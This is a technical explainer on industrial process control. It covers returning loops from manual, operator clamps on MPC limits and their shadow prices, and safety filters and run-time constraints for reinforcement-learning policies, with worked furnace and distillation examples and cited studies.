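When several controllers form a chain, operators switch them back starting with the innermost. In Siemens' example plant, the order is the cooling-water controller, the reactor temperature controller, then the MPC. While the cooling-water controller is in manual or has its own setpoint, the temperature controller should track a value that the cooling-water loop can take up. Otherwise the temperature controller's integral term winds up, as it would in a loop with a disconnected valve. Checking only the innermost loop would not reveal this windup.

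The full sequence takes time, and an operator may reasonably shorten it for a flow loop that was in manual for two minutes near its setpoint. Following it in full matters most after a long manual period, when the feed has changed, or when the loop strongly affects several CVs.

### Learned policies with memory

A learned policy can have the same problem. A recurrent neural network carries a hidden state, a set of numbers it updates from its inputs at each step. Other policies receive their own previous actions as inputs. If a policy also receives the accumulated error, that input winds up just as the integral term does.

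Suppose a policy sets four valves and an operator holds one of them. If the software feeds back the position the policy proposed for the held valve, the policy's memory records moves the plant never made, like the false record in the MPC. Feeding back the real position, the equivalent of tracking, avoids this. But the network may then receive inputs unlike any in its training, such as one valve standing still for an hour while the others move. It could then set the other three valves poorly, unless the designers included held valves in the training.

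A correct history does not guarantee a bumpless return either. For a PI controller, one subtraction gives the integral term that reproduces the valve's position. For a recurrent network, the designers would have to find a hidden state that makes the network output that position, and there may be none, or many that lead to different later actions. Even conventional controllers can be hard to initialize this way. Hanus and Bogaerts say that classical conditioning is generally restricted to controllers that meet certain conditions, including a stable inverse, so that the calculation from outputs back to inputs does not diverge.

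A partial override is harder than a full one because all the outputs usually share the hidden state. Adjusting that state to suit the valve returning from manual also changes the policy's commands to the three valves it still controls. An MPC avoids this because it stores each MV's moves separately.

Designers could instead train the policy to output changes in valve position and add them to the measured position, as in an incremental PID controller. The valve would then start where the operator left it, although a stale hidden state could still move it the wrong way afterwards. For a policy without memory, designers could add an offset equal to the difference between the valve's position and the policy's output, then fade it out over several minutes.

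Tests and designs for conventional controllers suggest that matching the memory can work when the mathematics allows it. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports an experiment that switched from manual to an incremental PI controller, then to another incremental control law and back. The transitions were smooth at rest and during a transient. *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses a method closer to what a recurrent policy would need. At the moment of switching, the method sets the incoming controller's state so that its hypothetical past inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible.

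*Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) also initializes a controller from past data, and notes that bumpless methods usually require a precise model of the full plant. Controllers initialized this way generally produced only moderate transients. All three works switch between whole controllers, none of which is a neural network. They do not show how a policy behaves when it regains control of one valve while still adjusting the others.

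## Limits left clamped, and who should be allowed to set them

The last step in returning a loop to the optimizer is widening its limits to their normal values, and this step is easy to leave undone. The unit still runs with narrow limits, and the operator who set them may have gone home. Clamps can therefore stay in place after the good reason for them is gone.

### How clamps accumulate

*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) repeats an observation from *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) that conditions on a large unit can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then the staff may have forgotten to lift the clamps they set. For example, an operator on a later shift may see an upper limit of 82 on the heat and not know whether it protects a tube that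 is still fouled or one that maintenance cleaned last week. Lifting the clamp risks trouble on that operator's own shift, while leaving it in place costs money that probably nobody on the shift will notice.

The average number of clamps in force is the rate at which operators set them multiplied by the average time each one stays. Suppose operators set one clamp a day. The controller usually has one clamp or none if each lasts half a day, but seven on average if each lasts a week, even though the operators are no more cautious.

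Each clamp can remove a degree of freedom. When the steady-state optimizer is a linear program, the number of MVs between their limits equals the number of CVs it holds at a limit. A controller with ten MVs can therefore push up to ten CVs to their limits, but only four if six of its MVs are clamped. If all ten are clamped, it only maintains the values that operators chose.

Well before that, the optimizer may make moves that look wrong. In a small two-MV example by Elnawawi and colleagues, a tight limit on one more CV shifts the most profitable point and reverses the planned change in one MV. If that MV were the feed rate, the optimizer would cut production.

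On a catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, the optimizer repeatedly lowered its target for the temperature at the outlet of the riser, the pipe where oil reacts with hot catalyst, over about 14 hours. It did this to keep the pressure drop across a catalyst valve above a safety limit, because oil flowing backwards there could cause an explosion. One of the three manipulated variables that could help, the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, was already at its upper limit, so the optimizer used the next one in its cost ranking, the riser temperature. An operator's clamp on the pressure difference would have had the same effect.

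Constrained MVs are also the usual setting for the ill-conditioning described earlier, according to Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou in *MPC*.

A controller with clamped limits still runs every minute, so the screen shows it as on. In a trade-magazine interview also titled *Model Predictive Control*, the consultant Mark Darby says that many MPCs are on more than 90% of the time and that this figure is not enough to judge them by. He would look at how much the controller uses its MVs and how much time it spends at MV limits compared with CV limits. Time at MV limits still needs interpretation, because a feed pump at full capacity is also at an MV limit, and that is not a fault.

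### One consultant's cracker

Boder describes a refinery that called him in to look at a catalytic cracker. The reactor, the regenerator and several distillation units had separate controllers under one optimizer, but the optimizer had been off for quite a while. He found that nearly all the controllers were constrained, which left the optimizer no degrees of freedom. Operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on controlled variables such as product analyses and pressure drops.

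He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in both refineries and petrochemical plants. He is one consultant, and plants tend to call in consultants when something has gone wrong. He gives no date, count of clamps or estimate of the cost. Other engineers describe the same mechanism, which makes his account believable, but they do not measure how common it is either.

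### Putting a price on a limit

*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of operators' limits on the main distillation column of a catalytic cracker. The group came from the Slovak University of Technology, a control company and the refiner Slovnaft. A Honeywell controller runs the column with 47 variables, and the analysis covered 58 limits, the high and low limits of 19 CVs and 10 MVs. For each limit, the group compared the value in the controller's technical documentation with the value operators had set. They built a steady-state copy of the controller's optimization problem and solved it for each of 48 hours of data.

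Their method relies on Lagrange multipliers, numbers that a solver produces along with the optimum. If $J^*$ is the lowest achievable cost and $\ell_i$ is an upper limit, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_i=-\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial \ell_i}$$

A limit's shadow price is the cost saved per unit of loosening the limit. It is zero if the optimum does not touch the limit.

In the column example from the first section, each extra unit of feed, with the heat and reflux it needs, adds about 0.0315 to the pressure drop. If a unit of feed earns 100 an hour, loosening the pressure-drop limit by 0.01 earns about 32 an hour, a rate of about 3,200 per unit of pressure drop.

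The price holds only for small changes, because a larger one runs into the next limit. At that price, loosening the pressure drop limit by 0.05 should earn about 160 an hour. But each added unit of feed reduces the lower temperature by 1.9 degrees. If that temperature is only 1 degree above its low limit, the feed can rise by just 0.52 units, and the gain stops at 52 an hour.

Vargan and colleagues checked their prices by returning one limit at a time to its documented value, solving the problem again, and dividing the saving by the distance the limit had moved. They illustrate the procedure with one hour of the data, when eight limits were active. They excluded one limit because its CV was already beyond it. Of the other seven, four were at their documented values and three were tighter. The last column of the table gives the price multiplied by the distance.

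| Limit | Operators' value | Documented value | Price from re-solving | Cost of the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV 20, high | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| CV 8, high | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| CV 1, high | 191.5 | 195 | 93.2 | 326 |

The multipliers matched these prices except for CV 1, where the multiplier was 100. The group recommended restoring all three limits. The operators had held the CV 20 limit for 12 hours and then restored it themselves, and the group thought the other two needed closer investigation.

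Sorting by price ranks CV 20 level with CV 8, although the clamp on CV 8 cost ten times as much. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers*, a poster by Vargan, Puk and colleagues on the same column, sorts by total loss instead, which seems more useful for deciding what to fix first. In its data from two days in February 2022, the high limit on CV 1 caused a loss almost the whole time, but the loss was small.

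The ranking of these costs may reflect the penalty settings as much as lost profit. The price of a soft limit cannot exceed the penalty for crossing it, and prices as round as 9,999 and 100 look like penalties that someone chose. The study also covers one column for two days and does not report how much the refinery earned by returning limits.

The method is likely to work worst where clamps have piled up. If operators of the illustration's column have clamped both heat and reflux at their present values, feed cannot rise while either is fixed, as with the frozen reflux in the first section. Returning either limit alone gains nothing, so re-solving one limit at a time would make both clamps look harmless. The multipliers don't reliably show each clamp's effect either, because the solver can assign the whole shadow price to one clamp or split it between them. At Slovnaft the clamps were few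 and moved the limits by 3% or less. On Boder's cracker, an engineer would have had to return limits in groups to see what they cost.

### Open limits or locked limits

Boder describes two schools of thought about what operators should be allowed to change. Most plants let them change MV and CV limits and drop any variable that is not critical. A few plants lock many of the limits, and operators can only switch the controller on or off and change the essential limits. Darby sees a trend towards letting operators change fewer limits.

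One argument for letting operators change limits is that they are responsible for keeping the unit safe at any hour and know things no sensor measures, such as that a pump is vibrating. People also use limits to give the controller routine instructions. An article in PTQ (2022), a refining trade magazine, describes operators slowly changing an upper limit to reach the feed rate that planners want. If limits are locked, operators may instead switch the MPC off and run the unit by hand. An engineer quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move the MVs once the MPC is out of service.

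Supporters of locked limits argue that a controller should be either working or visibly off. Operators cannot slowly disable a controller whose limits they cannot change. If it performs badly, they switch it off, and the engineers have to fix the real problem. Bainbridge similarly advised that automation should fail in an obvious way.

Suppose a cooling-water pump fails and a column can handle only 80% of its normal feed. With open limits, the operator lowers the upper limit on feed, and the MPC keeps both products on specification at the lower rate. With a locked feed limit, the controller may find the lower rate itself if its model covers the bottleneck. If not, the operator has to take over every MV during the upset. Open limits are clearly better here. The policy matters less in a major upset, since operators may well switch to manual under either one. Many leftover clamps also begin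 during upsets. According to Vargan and colleagues, operators usually tighten limits to reduce the effect of a disturbance.

Suppose, as in the furnace illustration, that a tube is overheating and the controller has no data on it, so that constraint is missing. If the limits are open, the operator can clamp a burner, which may make the tube hotter and lets everyone carry on without fixing the controller. If they are locked, the operator switches the MPC off. That protects the tube only if the manual settings are right, but it should lead someone to call an engineer. How soon that happens depends on the plant. In Boder's story, the optimizer stayed off for quite a while before anyone called him, so switching it off does not by itself force a repair.

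An operator who types 78 instead of 87 gives the optimizer a wrong limit, which it will act on within a minute or so. Two limits that are each reasonable can also conflict. Campher (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Predictive Controller Constraint Handling*, points out that limits given to an MPC may be impossible to satisfy together because nothing checks them against the process model. Locking the limits prevents operators from making these mistakes, but if the engineers locked in a wrong limit, an operator who notices it can only switch the controller off.

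Locking the limits therefore suits a plant with steady feed and an engineer on call, while leaving them open suits one with frequent moderate upsets. Boder also thinks the choice depends on the site and the operators. Neither he nor Darby offers data comparing plants that chose differently.

### Middle ways

Several arrangements would let operators act quickly without leaving their clamps in place for months.

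Hard outer bounds are the most established restriction on operator-set limits. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* show an MPC display with operator-set limits inside engineering hard limits. The outer bounds stop an operator from setting a limit too wide, but they don't prevent clamping, because clamped limits always lie inside them. Engineers could prevent clamping with a different rule, such as a minimum distance between the high and low limits of each MV, but that would get in the way of an operator who needs to freeze a valve.

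Clamps could be set to lapse after a fixed time, such as 12 hours, unless someone renews them, so that fewer are left on by mistake. In the Slovnaft data, this rule would not have affected the operators' 12-hour limit on CV 20, but longer limits would have needed renewal. But a clamp could lapse while it is still needed, and the optimizer could then start moving a damaged valve. It would be safer for the software to ask the operator on shift whether the clamp is still needed, and to keep it until someone answers. Boder, Darby and the Slovnaft group do not report trying expiry times, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

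A recorded reason would tell the next shift whether a clamp is still needed. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from an accident that was not about controller limits. Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover* reports that investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen people, named a failure to log information and an unstructured shift handover among the root causes. A recorded reason helps only if someone reads it, and Darby recommends that operations, planning and control staff review the limits together from time to time.

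Priced limits have the most direct evidence. *Model predictive controller solution analysis process*, a patent by Peterson, Punuru and colleagues, describes a way to give operators figures for the effect of changing a limit, and the Slovnaft refinery uses the procedure described above. Slovnaft's calculation took about seven seconds for each hour of data, so computing time is no obstacle. It is not known whether operators who see the prices return limits sooner.

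A price also leaves out the reason for a limit. At Slovnaft, the two highest prices, both above 20 million, were for limits at their documented values, and the group recommended keeping those limits. A clamp that protects a leaking flange may be expensive and still be right, and the operator who set it is probably the only person who knows that. Prices are therefore most useful next to a recorded reason, so that a supervisor can compare the clamp's cost with its purpose.

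## Clipping and projecting the actions of a learned policy

A learned policy does not respond to an operator's new limit unless its designers made limits an input. To enforce the limit anyway, engineers can add software, called a safety filter, safety layer or shield, that changes any action outside the limit before it reaches the plant. This can keep the limited MV where the operator wants it, but the effect on the rest of the unit depends on how the filter changes the action and whether the policy trained with it.

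### Five ways to change an action

Action clipping cuts each action back to its own limit and leaves the others alone. For an action $u$ with limits $u^-$ and $u^+$, the plant receives

$$\operatorname{clip}(u)=\max\bigl(\min(u,\,u^{+}),\,u^{-}\bigr)$$

Direction-preserving scaling shrinks all the moves by the same factor until each is within its limits, so the MVs still move in the planned proportions.

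Projection replaces the proposed action by the closest one that satisfies all the constraints together. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as an optimization problem:

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde u-u\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the proposed action, $\tilde u$ a candidate to replace it, and $s$ the list of constraints. The filter looks for the acceptable action with the smallest squared difference from $u$. If the only constraints are separate limits on each MV, the filter can minimize each squared difference separately, so projection gives the same result as clipping. The two differ only when a constraint involves several MVs at once, as a limit on a CV does.

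Action replacement swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, which need not resemble it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that methods in the literature substitute either a random permitted action or the output of a fail-safe controller.

Action masking restricts the policy to permitted actions before it chooses. If the policy picks from a short list of options, the software sets the probability of each forbidden option to zero and scales up the others to sum to one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole output range to fit the permitted range. If a heater's range is 0 to 100 and the limits are 20 and 80, an output of 100 becomes 80, and an output of 70, which was already permitted, becomes 62. Because this kind of mask changes nearly every action, the policy has to be trained with it.

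### A clipped move on the high-purity column

On the ill-conditioned column described earlier, raising the overhead composition by 0.01 and lowering the bottoms composition by 0.01 takes 0.71 more reflux and 0.71 more boilup. Suppose a learned policy proposes this move after an operator has limited boilup moves to 0.3 in either direction. The table shows the steady-state result of each method. As before, only the proportions matter.

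| Method | Reflux move | Boilup move | Overhead change | Bottoms change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| Clipping, or projection onto the boilup limit | +0.71 | +0.30 | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| Masking a policy that never trained with a mask | +0.71 | +0.21 | +0.44 | +0.54 |
| Scaling | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Projection that also limits each composition change to 0.02 | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
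| Replacement by no move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clipped move changes the overhead by 37 times the intended amount and shifts the bottoms composition in the wrong direction. Clipping removes 0.41 from the boilup move, which leaves 0.41 units of reflux unbalanced, and the column responds most strongly to this kind of imbalance. Scaling keeps reflux and boilup balanced and achieves 42% of the correction.

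Control engineers faced this problem long before learned policies. Marcopoli and Phillips (1993), in *Control Strategies for Systems With Limited Actuators*, distinguish two problems that a limited actuator causes. One is windup. The other, which they call directionality, is how to use the actuators that are still free. The tracking methods that return a loop smoothly from manual address windup, but a controller with perfect tracking can still send the column a badly unbalanced move.

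Scaling is one way to handle directionality. *Optimal directionality compensation in processes with input saturation non-linearities* (1999) proposes another, a compensator that chooses the permitted input whose effect on the plant is closest to that of the unlimited input, whereas projection chooses the permitted input closest to the unlimited input itself. On the column, the compensator would choose 0.299 units of reflux and 0.3 of boilup, almost the same as scaling. It needs a model of the plant, which a designer who chose a learned policy may have wanted to avoid. If each MV affected only its own CV, plain clipping would give the closest output, so the damage from clipping depends on how strongly the variables interact.

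Scaling also fails in the most common override, which is freezing a variable. If an operator freezes boilup, its allowed move is zero, so the common factor is zero and reflux can't move either. If the operator sets a limit below the MV's present value, no factor brings the MV inside it, because scaling only shortens moves. Scaling suits limits that leave the MV some room to move, and other cases need a method that calculates new values for the free MVs.

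The table shows where the column would settle if nobody corrected the move. The policy receives new measurements, however, and can remove the excess reflux before the compositions drift far. Whether it does so depends on what it learned, and it may never have encountered a clipped boilup move in training.

### Training with a filter in place

Suppose a filter caps the heat to a column at 80. If the policy proposes 81, 95 or 200, the plant receives 80. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) starts from the fact that proposals clipped to the same value lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the results of slightly different actions, but proposals above the cap all give the same result.

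For a projection, the missing information has a definite direction. If a proposal breaks one linear constraint $n^{\top}u\le c$, the projected action and its sensitivity to the proposal are

$$\Phi(u)=u-\frac{n^{\top}u-c}{n^{\top}n}\,n,\qquad \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial u}=I-\frac{n\,n^{\top}}{n^{\top}n}$$

Multiplying the second expression by $n$ gives zero. A small change to the proposal directly towards or away from the limit has no effect on the plant, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Changes along the limit still have their full effect.

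The furnace with two burners shows why the loss need not matter. The stream temperature is $2u_1+u_2$, the tube temperature is $u_1+1.5u_2$, and the policy starts by proposing no change to either burner. A limit that requires the tube to cool by 5 degrees makes the filter cut burner 1 by 1.5 units and burner 2 by 2.3. The stream then falls 5.4 degrees below its target. If training continues with this limit in force, the reward for a warmer stream favours more fuel at both burners. After the filter removes the blocked direction, the remaining update raises burner 1 by three units for every two units it cuts from burner 2. Training then reaches +2.5 for burner 1 and −5 for burner 2, which puts the stream back on target with the tube at its limit. The MPC found the same solution in the earlier illustration.

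Clipping or projecting actions hampers training when the best action lies inside the limits but the policy proposes one outside them. Suppose the best setting for burner 1 is +2, its limit is +5, and the policy proposes +20. The burner is set to +5, as it would be for a proposal of +19 or +21, so training gets no signal that a much lower value would be better. At a corner where several constraints meet, changing the proposal has no effect in even more directions. Process units often run at such corners, though the corner is usually the right place for them to run.

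Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Designers can train the critic on either the action the policy proposes or the action applied after filtering. If the critic learns from the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the environment, and a perfect critic is flat everywhere beyond the limit. If it learns from the applied action, the filter becomes part of the policy. The critic is then accurate, but the training signal has to pass back through the projection, which removes the part of the signal in the blocked direction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both arrangements. They expect the first to train more reliably in practice, because a real critic's errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow.

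Their analysis also shows that the choice makes no difference for algorithms in which the policy samples its actions at random and the critic values only states. With a random policy, an algorithm can also calculate the total probability of proposing an action beyond the limit. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) describes and generalizes Fujita and Maeda's method, which uses this probability. When a proposal of 95 is clipped to 80, the algorithm uses the total probability of proposing 80 or more instead of the probability density at 95, which makes the estimated gradient less noisy.

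The more common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. The penalty is usually a weight $w$ times the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions, which gives the policy a gradient back toward the limit when it proposes an action beyond it.

### Experiments on filters during training

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a two-rotor model of a drone in place, steering a point around obstacles, and running a battery and a heat pump in a building with solar panels. The table shows the mean return for TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one definite action for each state. Values closer to zero are better. They tried four penalty weights, and the table shows the best one for each task.

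| Task | Proposed action credited | Same, with penalty | Applied action credited | Same, with best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

On its own, crediting the applied action was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. It was the best or close to the best on every task when training added either a loss on the distance between the proposed and applied actions or a second critic that learned the long-run penalty for triggering the filter. However, the best penalty weight was picked afterwards, which makes the results in both penalized columns look better than they should, and returns varied a lot between runs. Crediting the applied action also took roughly 3 to 12 times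 as much computing time, because each training step has to differentiate through an optimization problem.

The number of corrections is perhaps more relevant to a plant. On the drone task, with the proposed action credited and no penalty, the filter changed the action 194 times on average. No variant averaged more than 200 corrections, so the filter was probably acting at nearly every step. A penalty weight of 2 reduced the average to 46 and improved the return. A policy trained entirely with a filter can therefore still depend on it almost all the time.

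A penalty can also make a policy too cautious. On the building task, a weight of 1 reduced the corrections from 17 to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the policy had learned to keep away from the limits, where operation was more profitable. The same caution would reduce profit on a process unit whose most profitable point lies on its constraints. With A2C, the other algorithm in the study, a weight of 2 cut the corrections from 17 to 2 and slightly improved the return. On the steering task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, heavy penalties worsened both the corrections and the return. With TD3 and a weight of 2, the corrections rose from 84 to 97 and the return fell from −34.2 to −48.1.

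Krasowski and colleagues earlier compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a drone, with five algorithms and ten training runs for each. Every method kept the system within its safe set, while the unfiltered policies still left it occasionally after training converged. On the drone task, random replacement gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest corrections. A penalty helped both replacement and projection.

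Their results also show that the choice of which action to credit can matter a lot. PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data come from its current policy, did badly on the pendulum when it combined projection with credit for the applied action. In test episodes, the filter still changed 76% of the actions in the continuous version of PPO and 28% in the version that chose from a fixed list. When PPO credited the proposed action instead, the filter changed 0% and 3%, respectively. The algorithms that can learn from other policies' data performed about the same on this task whichever action they credited.

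Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable model already exists, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimization without a solution. Replacement, which they prefer, is less suitable for partial overrides. In their tasks, the filter only has to keep the system safe, and discarding one bad action does little harm. But if an operator limits one of ten MVs, a filter that replaces the whole action also takes the other nine out of the policy's control.

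Older work gives some reason to think that policies adapt to a filter that is present throughout training. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) recorded a simulated spaceship in a corridor with a safety layer that steered it away from the walls. They coloured the ship red in proportion to the size of the correction, and it turned red less often as the policy learned to avoid them by itself. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends action masking from simple ranges to permitted sets of more general shapes, and demonstrates this on four benchmark tasks. The extension would allow a mask to represent a limit on a combination of actions.

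### A filter added after training

In all of these comparisons, the filter was active from the start of training. An operator clamps an MV after the policy has learned with the full range of every MV. How the other actions respond then depends on which measurements the policy learned to react to.

Suppose an operator caps burner 1 in the furnace at −5 to cool the tube, and software clips the policy's action to that limit. Three simple hypothetical policies would behave very differently. The first sets the burners from the feed temperature alone, which has not changed. The second reads the stream temperature and, for each degree below target, proposes 1.6 more units at burner 1 and 0.8 more at burner 2, which removes 80% of any disturbance when both burners are free. The third uses the accumulated error in the stream temperature, with the same two-to-one split between the burners.

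| Controller | Burner 1, proposed | Burner 1, applied | Burner 2 | Stream | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with the limit | −5 | −5 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Policy that reads the feed | 0 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Policy that reads the stream's error | +8.9 | −5 | +4.4 | −5.6 | +1.7 |
| Policy that reads the accumulated error | +20 | −5 | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The policy that reads only the feed does not respond to the cut, so the stream stays 10 degrees cold for as long as the clamp lasts. The policy that reads the stream's error calls for more heat from both burners, as it did in training, although burner 1 no longer responds. Burner 2 makes up less than half of the loss, and from then on the policy removes only 44% of any new disturbance. It would propose 8.9 units at burner 1 indefinitely. The policy with the accumulated error ends up where the MPC does, but only by winding up, so burner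 1 would jump by 25 units if the operator lifted the clamp.

The feed-reading policy is the only one of the four that cools the tube by the 5 degrees the operator wanted, because it does not compensate. An operator cannot rely on this, since the next policy may react to the stream temperature, and an ordinary control screen does not show which kind of policy is running.

A filter with a model of the stream can compensate in the policy's place. If the constraints require burner 1 to be at most −5 and the stream to be no colder than its target, the closest permitted action to "no change" is −5 and +10. This matches the MPC's action because the constraints leave almost no choice. With more freedom, the two actions differ because the smallest change is seldom the most profitable one. Under the limit on the tube alone, the filter cuts both burners and leaves the stream 5.4 degrees below its target.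 Training would have moved the policy away from that point, but a finished policy that keeps proposing no change stays there. The filter's action also depends on the units, since measuring one burner's fuel in different units changes which action counts as closest. Filters that look several steps ahead, covered in a later section, have more information but often still minimize the change to the policy's action.

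There is little direct evidence on filters used only at deployment. Krasowski and colleagues tabulate 21 general methods and mark only one, a shield that Bastani published in 2021, as being for deployment alone. The count is low partly because the survey also covers methods that protect training. Bastani's shield replaces the policy's action with a fail-safe one when danger is predicted, and he tested it on simulated models of a bicycle and of a cart balancing a pole. It guards against danger in general, which is a different problem from an operator clamping one MV for a shift.

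Until someone tests that case, the gap between the proposed and the applied action is probably the most useful thing to display. In the furnace, the gap at burner 1 would be 14 units for the second policy and 25 for the third, and it would last as long as the clamp did. An operator could tell from it that the policy has not adapted to the limit, and that burner 1 may move sharply when the clamp comes off. For the policy that reads only the feed, the gap would be only 5 units, and the cold stream would be the clearer sign.

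## Learned policies and constraints given at run time

A filter can keep a learned policy's actions inside an operator's new limit, but the policy still outputs the actions it learned without that limit. The other manipulated variables respond well only if the policy, or whatever software chooses the actions, accounts for the limit. How hard this is depends on how the new limit differs from those in training.

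### New values, new combinations and new quantities

A policy can receive the list of limits $\ell$ as an input, so that its action is $\pi_\theta(x,\ell)$. If an operator enters a list that training did not cover, the policy has to produce a sensible action with no practice on that list. Researchers therefore call this zero-shot generalization (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

In the furnace illustration, the stream temperature is $2u_1+u_2$ and the tube temperature is $u_1+1.5u_2$. Suppose a policy has to keep the tube at or below a limit $\ell$, and then bring the stream as close to its target as it can. For limits below zero, the best action with both burners free is

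$$u_1=-\tfrac{\ell}{2},\qquad u_2=\ell$$

A learned policy adapts most easily to a new value of a familiar limit. If it was trained with tube limits of −2, −4 and −6, it can find the action for −5 by linear interpolation. A limit of −20 is riskier, because the action stops following the same line once a burner reaches the end of its range, and training at −2 to −6 may never have reached that point.

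A new combination of familiar limits is harder because limits interact. Suppose training also varied a cap on burner 1, but only while the tube limit was loose, when the best setting for burner 1 was 0 and the cap made no difference. An operator then sets the tube limit at −5 and the cap at +1. The best action is +1 for burner 1 and −4 for burner 2, which leaves the stream 2 degrees cold. A policy that handled the two limits separately would hold burner 1 at its cap and set burner 2 to −5, leaving the stream 3 degrees cold and the tube cooler than necessary. Training included both limits, but never a case where the cap on burner 1 affected the right setting for burner 2. Ten limits at three values each give 59,049 combinations.

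The hardest limits for a learned policy to handle are those on quantities that training never constrained. Suppose the operator needs to cap the flue gas temperature. The policy has no input for this cap, and nothing in its training required it to learn how the burners affect the flue gas. Adding the input means training the policy again. An MPC also needs a model of the new quantity, but engineers can add that model without changing the rest of the controller.

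### A frozen variable as a stuck actuator

When an operator freezes an MV, one of the policy's outputs stops affecting the plant, just as if the valve had stuck. The remaining MVs may have to move much more than they did in training. If the feed cools and the stream loses 1 degree, the smallest combined correction is to raise burner 1 by 0.4 units and burner 2 by 0.2. If burner 1 is frozen, burner 2 has to rise by 1 unit, five times as much.

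Sometimes the right response is one the policy never needed before. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) uses language-model agents to propose setpoints for a simulated reactor that gives off heat. If the reactor's cooling valve sticks nearly closed, the remedy is to lower the inlet flow setpoint so that there is less heat to remove. A policy trained only with a working cooling valve would probably not have learned to cut the feed to control temperature.

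Most research on learned policies with stuck actuators concerns aircraft and robots. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, trained a controller for a jet aircraft offline and tested it with six failures, including a rudder jammed at −15° and ailerons that had lost 70% of their effect. The aircraft remained stable and completed a climbing turn. A policy that receives tracking errors can partly compensate for a jammed surface without identifying the fault, as the furnace policies that received the stream temperature did. But completing a turn is a less demanding test than finding the most profitable operating point with one MV unavailable.

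*Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a robot arm's policy was robust to joint failures, including partial ones, whether or not they had appeared in training. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) also claims better stability outside the training conditions, with a policy that adapts during flight. The developers tested their own method in each case, so the results show that generalization to unseen faults is possible on those machines but are weak evidence about a plant.

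Reinforcement learning may also have the advantage of not needing an explicit goal state, so it can carry on when a fault has made the normal goal unreachable, as *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) argues. Soft CV limits give industrial MPCs a similar benefit by letting them aim for the nearest reachable point.

An operator's freeze should be easier to handle than a fault, because the software can give the policy the frozen value and a flag that marks the MV as unavailable. Designers could freeze random MVs at random values during training. In a unit with ten MVs, there are 1,023 possible sets of one or more frozen MVs, but only 55 of them contain one or two. Designers might reasonably concentrate on those 55, although the cracker that Boder visited, where nearly everything was clamped, would have been far outside them.

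Process benchmarks do not always test this. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) builds 13 scenarios on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant from the Siemens example. The scenarios change disturbances and setpoints, but none includes a stuck valve.

### Site limits in two commercial cooling plants

The best-documented case of a learned controller under real operating limits does not use a policy network. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane on two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of large buildings. One plant served a university campus, the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller worked in steps of five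 minutes:

1. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 limits on the actions themselves. Each action set up to 12 quantities, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps in service.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each candidate. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements would reach in the next 15 minutes.
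3. It discarded every candidate that did not satisfy $\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$, where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, $\sigma$ their disagreement, $\alpha$ a margin set to 1, and $u$ the limit.
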